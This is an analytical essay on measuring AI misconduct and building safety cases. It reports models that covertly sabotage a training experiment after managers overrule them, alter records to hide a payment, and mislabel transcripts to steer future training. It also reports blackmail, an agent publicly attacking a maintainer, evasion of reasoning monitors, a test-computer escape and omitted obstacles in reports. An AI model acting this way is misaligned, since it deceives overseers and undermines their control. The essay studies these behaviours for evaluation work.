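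Goals had the most consistent strategic effect. When a stated goal or a goal conflict had a statistically significant effect on a model in an environment, it increased misconduct in 92% of cases. This suggests a general tendency rather than a quirk of one scenario, although the 92% excludes cases with no significant effect. Whether the misconduct would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence that the models were not calculating consequences. However, the environments often conveyed this feature subtly, so the models may have missed it.

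The total for Claude Opus 4.5 obscures large differences between environments. The judge flagged 532 of its 8,307 runs, all in two of the eleven environments. In one, the model handled a stream of company email, and the judge flagged 188 of 3,093 runs. In the other, a user asked the model to send an email opposing a large purchase of computer chips, and the judge flagged 344 of 2,420. The judge flagged none of the 2,794 runs in the remaining nine environments. Each of those had between 182 and 503 runs, so the true rate in any one of them could still be as high as 0.6% to 1.6%, depending on the number of runs.

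Järviniemi and colleagues offer a benign explanation for the flags from the chip purchase. Claude models often asked the user for clarification before sending an email with such large consequences, and a sharper conflict within the company is a good reason to ask. If this explanation is right, almost two thirds of Opus 4.5's flagged runs may show caution. When the researchers excluded this environment and three others with debatable verdicts, the effects of goals and goal conflicts became much smaller in the more capable half of the models.

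Another of the debatable environments shows how incompetence can look like concealment. Models had to review records of other AI runs for cheating and recommend whether to deploy the system. The judge flagged Llama 3.3 70B in 7,107 of 7,118 runs, which would look like a dense region of dishonesty on an ordinary map. But many models had failed to read all the records, so a model could recommend deployment without knowing about the cheating.

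This kind of analysis also describes the region's boundary. Suppose the odds of misconduct start at 1 to 50, and that a goal conflict multiplies them by 5, encouragement to act independently by 4, and a stated goal by 3.

| Features present | Probability of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Any one | 6–9% |
| Any two | 19–29% |
| All three | 55% |

The eliciting region consists of the contexts with all three features at a threshold of 0.5, and of those with at least two at 0.1. This description also covers combinations that nobody has tried, whereas a filled cell on a map of prompt styles doesn't show why its prompt worked.

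The boundary is only approximate. In the few pairs of models and environments that Järviniemi and colleagues checked, a regression that also included features specific to each environment captured about half of the variation that any such regression could explain. The standard 12 features alone often captured much less. The regression also assumes that each feature multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the other features. A brief search for exceptions found none, but another experiment from 2026 found a striking case in which two features had to occur together.

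### A narrow condition with near-total density

In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) wrote 100 scenarios in ten fields, such as finance, healthcare and research. Each scenario listed three harmful actions an agent had already taken, then offered the model two safe and two unsafe ways to continue. Every model was given the same scenarios both with a neutral system prompt and with one sentence added to it. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the model chose an unsafe option.

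| Model | Neutral prompt | One sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 76% | 100% |

The sentence had almost no effect without the harmful history. When the earlier actions were all safe, none of the 17 models chose an unsafe option in more than 8% of scenarios. For the four models at the top of the table, neither the history nor the sentence elicited unsafe choices on its own, so a tester who tried them one at a time would have found almost nothing. A design that varies features independently, like Järviniemi and colleagues', would include both in a quarter of its contexts if each appeared in half of them.

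The region is therefore a small part of the space of contexts, but almost every scenario inside it elicits the behaviour, as in Model C's family of related conversations. It also passes the test for a fair choice of denominator, because we can describe it without mentioning the failures, as contexts that contain both a record of misconduct and this sentence. The searcher's effort is an unlikely explanation, since all 17 models got the same handwritten sentence and Rodríguez Salgado describes no automated search for it.

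It is less clear what the models are disposed to do. They may follow the added instruction whether the record is good or bad, in which case the same disposition produced good choices after a good record. But some choices went further than the record. In a scenario about a student who had manipulated thesis data, nine of the 17 models chose to backdate a document that would justify the manipulation.

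The edge of the region also differs between models. With the sentence present and one harmful action in the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose an unsafe option in every scenario, Sonnet 4.6 in 44% and GPT-5.5 in at most 3%. With two harmful actions, Sonnet 4.6 reached 98% and GPT-5.5 reached 76%. The models would look nearly identical if compared at three harmful actions.

Rodríguez Salgado collected only one response per scenario and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where possible. The models chose among written options and took no actions. Some figures are also unstable. Opus 4.7 made unsafe choices in 91% of scenarios in the main experiment but in only about 70% in a later one under nominally the same condition. When Rodríguez Salgado reordered the options, Gemini's rate under the neutral prompt fell from 76% to 47%, so part of its large region came from a preference for certain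 positions in the list. Meyer and colleagues found a similar response bias in questionnaires. None of these problems is big enough to explain a jump from 0% to over 90%.

### When the auditor's method changes the score

Developers increasingly use language models as auditors that invent scenarios, play the user and score the results. The published rate of a behaviour may depend heavily on how the auditor works. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) changed only the auditing method, keeping the same model (Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model), behaviour (encouraging self-harm) and 100 scenarios. A judge rated how strongly each conversation showed the behaviour from 0 to 10, and the table gives the average as a percentage.

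| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One conversation per scenario | 23.5% |
| The best of several conversations | 51.0% |
| Messages that the auditor revises after seeing earlier scores | 66.2% |
| Sampling that favours responses showing the behaviour | 99.5% |
| Revised messages and favoured responses together | 100% |

All the methods except the single-conversation one used about the same computing time. The differences between methods resemble those between search algorithms on the same grid, but here the scenarios also stayed the same. Simply keeping the best of several conversations more than doubled the score.

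The search method also affected comparisons between models. With the best of several ordinary conversations, Qwen3.5-4B looked safer than Llama-3.2-3B by over 30 points on three behaviours: encouraging self-harm, reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. With the strongest method, the two looked equally unsafe. Skapars and Manino assume that the strongest method comes closest to the true worst case because it finds more examples. That is a reasonable way to estimate the worst case, but it doesn't show which model is safer in ordinary use.

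A high score also did not show how often users would see the behaviour. Skapars and Manino counted how many ordinary replies a model had to produce before the highest-scoring one matched the score of one reply from the sampling that favours the behaviour. The count ranged from 11 to 898 across six combinations of model and behaviour. On Qwen3.5-4B, this sampling raised the scores for political bias and for encouraging self-harm by similar amounts, 48 and 44 points, but matching it took 63 ordinary replies for political bias and 898 for self-harm.

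On average, the words in the favoured replies were at least as likely under the original model as the words in ordinary replies. But a reply can still be of a very rare kind even when each of its words is likely given the words before it. Like the propensity bound, the method finds a behaviour without estimating how common its contexts are.

One of the eight behaviours was a harmless control, bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations. The models differed most on this behaviour, and Skapars and Manino suggest that Gemma-4-E4B may simply be harder to steer towards anything. A low score for a dangerous behaviour might then reflect general resistance to steering rather than a specific reluctance to do harm. Controls like this would help with the original ambiguity about shutdown. If it takes the same effort to make a model resist shutdown as to make it talk about goblins, the resistance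 is weak evidence of self-preservation.

### Fitting a level instead of drawing a map

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to separate a model's propensity mathematically from the effect of the test scenarios. They borrow from item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate a person's ability while allowing for the difficulty of each question. A harder exam lowers everyone's marks but shouldn't lower the estimate of anyone's ability, and in the same way a more tempting set of scenarios should produce more failures without changing the estimate of the model's propensity.

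Each task's lower and upper limits, l and u, mark out an ideal band, and the chance of success for a model at level θ is:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The value of a controls how sharp the limits are, and the researchers adjust it so that the chance of success is close to 0.5 at either limit. The value of A makes the chance 1 at the middle of the band.

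Their example offers a choice of $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble pays the most on average, $15. A very reckless model would choose the $500 gamble, which pays $5 on average, and a model that was even slightly too cautious would take the $10. On a scale from −3 (risk-seeking) to +3 (risk-averse), the band for this question runs from −3 to 1.

Several such questions together can be used to estimate a model's level. Suppose the model succeeds on a question with a band from −3 to 1 and on another from −1 to 3, but fails on one from 0 to 2. If the limits were perfectly sharp, its level would have to lie between −1 and 0. With softer limits, the researchers choose the level that makes the whole pattern of successes and failures most likely. Adding a hundred questions with bands from 0 to 2 would greatly increase the number of failures but barely change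 this estimate. The failing region of a map, by contrast, can grow just because a tester adds more hard cases.

The protection depends on the bands being right. GPT-4.1 assigned them by following written guidelines, and the tests were simple multiple-choice questions, about 250 for each of four propensities: risk, introversion, answering beyond one's knowledge, and preferring red over blue. Nobody has fitted a level in this way for serious misconduct, where it is much harder to tell which level each scenario requires.

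The fitted level also depends on the system prompt. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instructed 12 models to adopt levels from −3 to +3. The instructed and fitted levels had a correlation of at least 0.9 in most cases, so the method detects deliberate shifts. The correlation was lower for some models, such as GPT-4o, which had only 0.60 for introversion. Without a system prompt, Llama 3.2 had a level of −2.79 for risk, which is extremely risk-seeking, while the newer Llama 3.3 was moderately cautious at 0.78.

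There is modest evidence that this approach helps to predict behaviour on new tasks. The researchers trained a program to predict whether a model would succeed on each task in six benchmarks, first from the abilities the task required and then from the task's propensity bands as well. Accuracy was how often the program scored a success above a failure, with 0.5 expected from guessing. On benchmarks absent from training, adding the bands raised accuracy by 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of the 12 models. On tasks from the benchmarks used in training, the bands made no reliable difference. The program used the tasks' bands, not the models' fitted levels, so this result tests the fitted levels only indirectly.

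A single level also can't describe every disposition. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous fish recipes behaved well except in maritime contexts, a pattern that one averaged level would hide. An evaluator could detect such a pattern by checking whether failures cluster in tasks the model should pass given its fitted level.

### Should contrived contexts count?

Even a carefully controlled effect may come from a scenario that no real user would create. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not intend, and compare it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that researchers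 on scheming should avoid the same mistakes.

A single transcript of a model plotting against its replacement, however vivid, is an anecdote in this sense. The critique influenced the methods of Järviniemi and colleagues, who varied many features to avoid depending on anecdotes. They acknowledge, however, that their environments are still artificial. Their precautions help show what causes misconduct in those environments, but don't show that the same causes operate in ordinary use.

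An online essay, *AIs will be used in “unhinged” configurations*, replies that ordinary use is already strange. Programmers leave coding agents running unattended overnight in loops that repeat one prompt until the task is finished. Real system prompts pressure models with urgent commands in capital letters. Some Gemini models have fallen into endless loops of reasoning while they still had access to tools. During ordinary coding work at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 changed a setting whose name included a warning that anyone who misused it would be fired. A reader of the essay adds that developers increasingly optimise their prompts automatically, which tends to make the prompts odd.

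The reply is convincing about individual features. Pressure and lack of supervision clearly occur in real use, so a tester shouldn't exclude a context just because it contains them. But the reply doesn't show that they often occur together with a threat of deletion, a conflict of goals and a convenient chance to do harm. The essay describes its examples as more relevant to accidents than to misalignment. Instructions to act independently had one of the largest effects in the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, and overnight coding agents often get such instructions. That effect may carry over to real use even if the full test scenario never occurs there, which is another reason to study features separately.

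For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Anthropic researchers and their collaborators (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) searched deliberately for misconduct in elaborate simulations. They wrote scenarios, had an AI auditor run them, read the transcripts and kept the most compelling cases. They then ran each fixed scenario 20 times per model. They warn that a low rate of misconduct may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that would elicit it from that model.

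In one scenario, a research agent at an AI company objects to a training experiment, and its managers overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did, though most of them sometimes interfered openly. With only 20 runs, Gemini's true rate of covert interference in this scenario could be between about 34% and 74%, and a model with no covert cases could have a rate of up to 16%.

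The researchers had tuned this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so Gemini's score partly reflects their effort. But Opus 4.5, which got similar attention, interfered openly in eight runs and never covertly, so effort alone poorly explains the difference between the two models.

Another scenario provides stronger evidence because the highest rates came from models it was tuned on less. In it, a company founder asks an agent to alter records to hide a suspicious payment. Lynch and colleagues developed much of this scenario against Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, yet Opus 4.5 tampered with the records in only two of 20 runs. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 and Grok 4.3 in 19. If a scenario tailored to one model works even better on others, it probably falls within a large region of contexts that elicit the behavior from those others. The models with low rates are harder to interpret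 because a different version of the scenario might have worked on them.

In a more controlled experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which an AI agent had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label for all 18 was "non-compliant". In the standard prompt, they told the judge that developers would use non-compliant transcripts to train future models not to behave that way, and in a reversed prompt, that developers would use compliant ones instead.

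| Judge | Wrong labels, standard prompt | Wrong labels, reversed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |

Carelessness or a general liking for one label would have produced similar rates under both prompts. The change suggests that the judges were protecting behaviour they approved of, and some judges' written reasoning included this motive. Selection may have enlarged the effect, because the researchers had already noticed such mislabelling and chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. For the same reason, they warn against using the results to rank companies. The effect also depended on the task's wording. When the researchers defined compliance more strictly, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because it declined to give a label.

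A contrived scenario can also have a counterpart in real life. Lynch and colleagues describe a volunteer maintainer of widely used software who rejected code from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him. The incident shows that coercion by an agent is possible outside a laboratory, though one incident doesn't establish a rate.

### Models that recognise tests

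Another drawback of contrived scenarios is that models often recognise them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which committed by far the most covert sabotage, also wrote most often that it might be in a test, in 12 of 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. The difference is too small to show that suspicion caused the sabotage. But a model can recognise a test without saying so, and Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that this happened in the other eight runs.

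Järviniemi and colleagues had a sample of Claude Opus 4.5's runs checked for signs that the model suspected a test. It did in 69% of the company email runs and 6% of the chip purchase runs. The model's flagged behaviour came from these two environments, and each has a different weakness as evidence of its disposition. The model usually suspected that the company email situation wasn't real. It rarely showed suspicion in the chip purchase, but its conduct there has a benign explanation.

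A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort a result in either direction. It can act as a mask, in the philosophers' sense, by making the model behave well. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of test awareness raised its rate of blackmail in an older scenario from 0% to about 7%. But a model may also behave worse when it thinks nothing is at stake. The essay on unhinged configurations cites a finding by Abdelnabi and colleagues that models comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences.

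A model's suspicion that it is being tested can even produce a false positive. In one run that Järviniemi and colleagues describe, Claude Haiku 4.5 called the scenario a test and refused to take part. The judge counted this as misconduct because the model hadn't reported the scenario's security incident.

Less dramatic scenarios would solve only part of the problem. In the three Claude 4.5 models, a goal conflict or a threat at most doubled the odds that the model would voice suspicion, a weaker effect than the researchers had expected. Small details of format may also matter. The most capable models behaved slightly differently when their instructions used a label for written reasoning that is common in published safety tests. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence for researchers' belief that models learn to associate the label with tests.

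Models can also mistake real use for a test. The essay on unhinged configurations describes Gemini 3 refusing to believe that the year was 2025 and accusing the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of faking the evidence. A model without a search tool or the current date may treat real requests as fiction in the same way. Because contexts in which a model suspects a test also occur in real use, they have some weight in the operational profile, and a tester shouldn't simply discard those runs.

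In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI argue that most safety tests cover too few situations, represent real use poorly and are recognisable as tests. To avoid contrived scenarios, they take anonymised conversations between users and an earlier model, keep the opening of each and have the new model write the next response. Because the contexts come from real use and no searcher has tuned them, the results can support an estimate of how often users would see a failure. But the method can only repeat situations that users of the earlier model created, so it will miss opportunities for misconduct that arise only once people give the new model more power.

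## What can a safety case claim from a map, a worst case, or both?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its author breaks one claim about the whole system into claims small enough to check, then supplies evidence for each. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, though it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

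*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Its top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the expected harm above a set threshold. This depends on three further claims: the assistant can add to the harm only by helping novices along one route, the safeguards and the company's procedures keep the risk from that route below the threshold, and the safeguards will stay in place. The second claim rests in turn on narrower ones, such as that the red team is more competent than the novices. The evidence for this is the credentials of the red team's contractors and the large sums they earn for succeeding.

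The argument needs every one of its claims to be true, so doubts about them add up. If a case depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, there is only about a 60% chance that all of them are.

Developers can use maps and worst cases in a safety case as evidence for particular claims about a behaviour. They might claim that the behaviour is rare in expected use, that no attacker with a stated budget can produce it, that the model has no tendency towards it, or that the new version is no worse than the last.

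### Rare in expected use

Direct evidence that failures are rare comes from a random sample of uses drawn from the operational profile. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A tester who sees no failures in 15,000 random draws can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 5,000, which still allows 200,000 failures in a billion uses.

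| Random draws without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3 million |
| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 200,000 |
| 54,000 | 1 in 18,000 | about 56,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

The test in the third row is about as large as a simulation in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which compared two models on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. That is large by current standards, but even a perfect score would not rule out tens of thousands of failures.

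One failure in 15,000 draws raises the limit on the failure rate to about 1 in 3,200. Fixing the fault doesn't restore the lower limit, because the repaired model is a different model and needs fresh draws. If the judge misses half of all failures, the limit doubles. The sample must also resemble the use that the claim is about. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company's internal use reflects its researchers' habits and may not represent other settings.

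None of the 15,000 queries that Munshi and colleagues sent to GPT-5-Mini scored above 0.5, but the rule of three can't be used to infer that the model's failure rate is below 1 in 5,000. The queries in a quality-diversity search are not random or independent, and their mix does not reflect how people use the model.

A developer could try to justify the inference by claiming that the searched prompts are at least as likely to fail as ordinary ones. This is often plausible, since the search is designed to find failures. But it would be false for the model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous fish recipes if none of the searched prompts mentioned the sea. The developer would have to state the assumption as a separate claim in the safety case and defend it. The same applies to a forecast of the tail, which relies on an assumption about the shape of a curve instead of millions of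 draws.

### Out of reach of a stated attacker

A search for worst-case prompts can show that a model fails on some prompt, but not that it never fails, because a thousand unsuccessful attempts rule out only the prompts that were tried. To claim that no attacker can succeed, a developer needs an upper bound on what attackers can achieve. The developer can get one only for attackers with limited resources, by arguing that the red team was better equipped than they are.

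Clymer and colleagues show how to include the red team's effort in an estimate of risk. Experts first write harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Each member of the red team tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots the number answered against the time spent. A separate team measures how much time a real attacker would lose to account bans. The developer then adds this time and extends the curves.

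Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day, and E(r) the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Work that would take r/Q days with an unprotected assistant now takes r/Q + E(r) days, so the two chances of success are related by:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The expected harm per year is then

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. Subtracting the harm expected without any assistant gives the harm that the assistant adds.

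As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose fifty novices a year make a serious attempt. With an unprotected assistant, 40% of them would persist for the 20 days needed, and each of those would have a 10% chance of success, so two attempts a year would succeed. If safeguards add another 60 days and only 5% of novices would persist for all 80, the number of successes falls to 0.25 a year. If novices with no assistant would succeed 0.05 times a year, the assistant with safeguards adds 0.2 successes a year.

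The size of the eliciting region and the highest elicitation probability affect this calculation only indirectly, by changing how much time the attacker needs. A large region shortens the search for a first success. A universal attack, which works on any request, removes nearly all the effort after that, and in the example it would take the figure back to two a year.

For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working after release and the developer to correct any dangerous deployment within a month. In a simulation with example settings, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal attack appeared, so a one-month response was fast enough. They admit the approach is hard to apply where a few requests, or a few days, are enough to cause serious harm.

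They also call it a toy model with very uncertain inputs. A developer can allow for this by choosing pessimistic values, but Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations that are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, doubling the number of attempts, the damage, the chance of success and the share of novices who persist makes the estimate 16 times as high. If pessimistic values make every model look too dangerous, a developer can't use the estimates to decide which one to hold back.

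OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one worst case in the form this claim requires. For attacks that adapt over several turns, the card plots success against the attacker's budget, and at a budget of n attempts the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all n. For instructions planted in text that the model reads, the card instead gives an average rate of resistance, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 98%. With 1,000 tries, the chance against the newer model would be 88%. The average is therefore much more reassuring for someone who meets an occasional attack than for someone an attacker has singled out.

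### No such tendency

A claim that the model lacks a tendency is the hardest to support, because the tendency may appear only in circumstances that never came up in testing. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues needs a claim of this kind, that the model behaves in use as it did in the evaluation. They support it mainly by argument: helping novices is unlikely to serve any aims the model has of its own, and models don't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing.

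The premise about faking dates from 2025 and has weakened since. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In its September guidelines, OpenAI suggests tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

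An assessment that began in November 2026 shows what a fuller argument might contain. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. As thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.
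- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

The claim about red teaming depends on a search for the worst case, and the claim about internal use depends on a rate. The claim about training is about causes, which neither a map nor a worst case can establish. If the reasoning behind subversion were undetectable, a clean record in tests and in use would be much weaker evidence.

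A map can support a narrower claim. Suppose a tester samples many contexts in which misconduct would serve some aim, along with matching contexts in which it wouldn't, and finds equally little misconduct in both. The developer can then claim that the model showed no tendency to misbehave in pursuit of that aim in those families of contexts. This is weaker than claiming that the model has no such tendency, but readers can check it and see which families the tester left out.

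### No worse than the last version

A comparison between two versions of a model can be valid even when errors make an absolute claim about either one unreliable, provided the errors affect both versions alike. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore underestimated how often these models respected warnings, but the models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the ranking was informative.

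In the simulation of 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The strength of this evidence depends on how many flags each model received. A drop from 20 flags to 10 would be weak evidence, since two models that misbehave equally often would differ by at least that much about one time in ten, whereas a drop from 200 to 100 would almost never happen by chance.

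A version can also be better on average and worse in one respect. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. OpenAI also found that it was less resistant to attack prompts, and adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests. An overall score could hide both declines, much as the total number of passes hid the missing tool in Yadav's experiment. A map that uses the same axes for both versions shows where the newer one is worse.

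OpenAI has treated a regression as a reason to cancel one release but not another. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to the Wall Street Journal's report, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it did so because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pressed on with tasks without asking permission. GPT-6.2 followed nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Earlier, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* had reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released it, noting that the absolute rates were low. A comparison with an earlier model evidently isn't enough without some view of what level is acceptable.

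The choice of reference version also matters. If each release may fail up to 10% more often than the one before, the tenth may fail 2.6 times as often as the original. Comparing every version with a fixed reference prevents this drift.

The choice of prompts can favour the newer model. The fixed attack prompts in the GPT-6 Astra card came from attackers instructed to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says those models' lower scores are therefore expected. As an extreme case, suppose that two versions each fail in 1% of contexts and that the two sets of failures are independent. On prompts collected from the old version's failures, the old version fails every time and the new one fails 1% of the time, so the new version seems a hundred times safer even though both fail equally often across all contexts. For a fair comparison, evaluators would search equally hard for failures in both versions,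 then test each version on the prompts that made the other fail.

### Blank cells and missing axes

A safety case's author should record each blank cell in the map as a gap. Suppose the explored cells account for 99.9% of expected use, and random sampling has shown that the failure rate there is at most 1 in 5,000. If the developer knows nothing about the other 0.1% and assumes that the model always fails there, the upper bound on the overall failure rate rises to about 1 in 830, and the blank cells contribute five sixths of it.

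The developer can close the gap by drawing random prompts of the missing kind, or by preventing the system from operating in those contexts. Failing that, the developer can explain in the safety case why the gap is tolerable, for example because the combination of features never occurs. Assuming that the model misbehaves in every blank cell is safe but may raise false alarms, since a model that never misbehaves could have blank cells too.

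Some gaps don't appear on the map. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work for long periods. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring some access. A map with no axis for task length would have had no blank cell to show this gap. Tests with a single prompt may also miss what a model does as a conversation develops, according to an Anthropic paper from November 2026 described in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

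Nobody can count the axes a map leaves out, but a safety case can at least list the ones it used and commit the developer to stop if a failure turns up outside them. Transluce, which is to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, may be able to identify some of the missing axes.

### Repairing a model against its map

A developer can use a map to decide where to start repairs, and a second map to see what the repairs changed. But once the developer trains the model on the failing prompts, the map is no longer independent evidence. The measured region shrinks whether the model has lost the tendency or has only learned to behave well in contexts that resemble the mapped ones.

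The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained partly on insecure code shows that the worry is realistic. A map made from the standard questions would have shown almost no failures, even though a system prompt resembling the coding material made the model fail. The researchers weren't repairing a mapped region, so the result shows that training can leave a tendency hidden behind good scores, but not how often repairs do this.

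However, GPT-6 Astra's training seems to have taught it more than a list of prompts. Half of the fixed attack prompts in the model's card came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. The multi-turn attackers were also new to the model and quite different from those used in training, yet it resisted them better than earlier models did. These results don't show whether the improvement extends to misconduct that no attacker provokes.

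To avoid the same danger, Clymer and colleagues let the developer use the red team's prompts to patch individual vulnerabilities, as it would after release, but not for any other training. Otherwise the safeguards could become fitted to one team's habits.

A developer who wants to use a map to repair a model could do something similar by training on prompts from half of the failing cells. If the other half improved just as much, the repair would have generalised. It would be better to hold back whole subjects or styles than a random half, because the search often fills a cell by altering a prompt from another, so random halves would contain closely related prompts. The developer would then run a fresh search with a different method. OpenAI converts confirmed findings from its auditing agents into fixed tests, which can detect when an old fault returns but can't show that no new one has appeared.

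### What developers reported in 2026

Most figures that developers reported for unwanted behaviour in 2026 were rates, and they used worst cases chiefly for attacks and capabilities. For hacking, for example, Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in any of ten attempts, because a real attacker can try repeatedly. For honesty, it reports an average over 1,000 scenarios that pressure the model to contradict what it knows. The model was honest in 44.8% of the cases where Meta could establish what it knew (95% interval about ±3 percentage points).

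That interval describes uncertainty about the average, not the range across contexts, which can be much wider. When Meta added a system prompt that made the model reason through the conflict, honesty rose by about 12 points, four times the margin of error. Two system prompts are too few to make a map, but they show how much results can depend on a part of the context that an evaluation holds fixed. Meta also tested for power-seeking and for resistance to correction. It says it found nothing concerning, but it withheld the results because the research was too immature to interpret.

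Meta's overall argument is that the model adds no frontier risk because its capabilities are no greater than those of other open models and its bad tendencies are about as common as in most of them. This comparison sets a low bar for honesty, since one of the other models, gpt-oss-120b, scored 87.3%. Meta also left out attackers who retrain the model, though anyone can do so once the weights are public.

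OpenAI's reports mix several kinds of figure. The GPT-6 Astra card gives rates on deliberately difficult conversations and warns that they don't represent ordinary use. It also gives the budget curve for attacks and the flags from simulated coding work. A later correction adds that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company tests safety at the lowest reasoning settings, which cover the vast majority of use, and tests capabilities at maximum effort to get an upper bound. Testing safety at the common settings suits a claim about how often failures occur, but doesn't show whether the model behaves worse when it reasons for longer.

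OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the kind of argument that such figures fit into. OpenAI reviews a model before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release. At each stage it asks whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach. During research it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and as access widens it relies more on the model's good behaviour. Evidence about dispositions therefore matters most at the stage where the range of contexts is widest.

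For Anthropic, the simulations by Lynch and colleagues give rates within scenarios that the researchers selected because they produced misconduct, so the results are closer to a set of local worst cases than to a sample of actual use. According to Rathod (2026), the system card for Claude Mythos Preview also describes individual incidents, including an escape from a secured test computer. All the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model. Such incidents show that a behavior is possible but not how often it occurs.

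The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first for risk assessment, because of OpenAI's broader set of tests and its work with outside testers. A broad set of tests is welcome, but it supports a claim about coverage only if the developer also says what the tests leave out.

### Releasing models A, B and C

The same model can be acceptable in one use and not in another. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best aligned model so far and also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, partly because people would give it more freedom. Rathod relays a comparison from the model's card to clients who hire a more capable mountain guide for more dangerous climbs.

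Suppose a developer is considering the three invented models for a public chatbot and for an agent. Model A always fails in one context in a million, B fails 2% of the time everywhere, and C always fails in one family of 1,000 contexts. The chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, spread evenly over the million contexts. A chatbot failure means bad advice, and the developer will accept 200 failures a day, or 1 in 50,000 conversations. The agent performs 1,000 tasks a day on an electricity company's control systems, spread evenly over the same contexts, and a failure could cause a blackout. The developer will accept at most a 1% chance of any agent failure in a year, which requires a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 36 million tasks.

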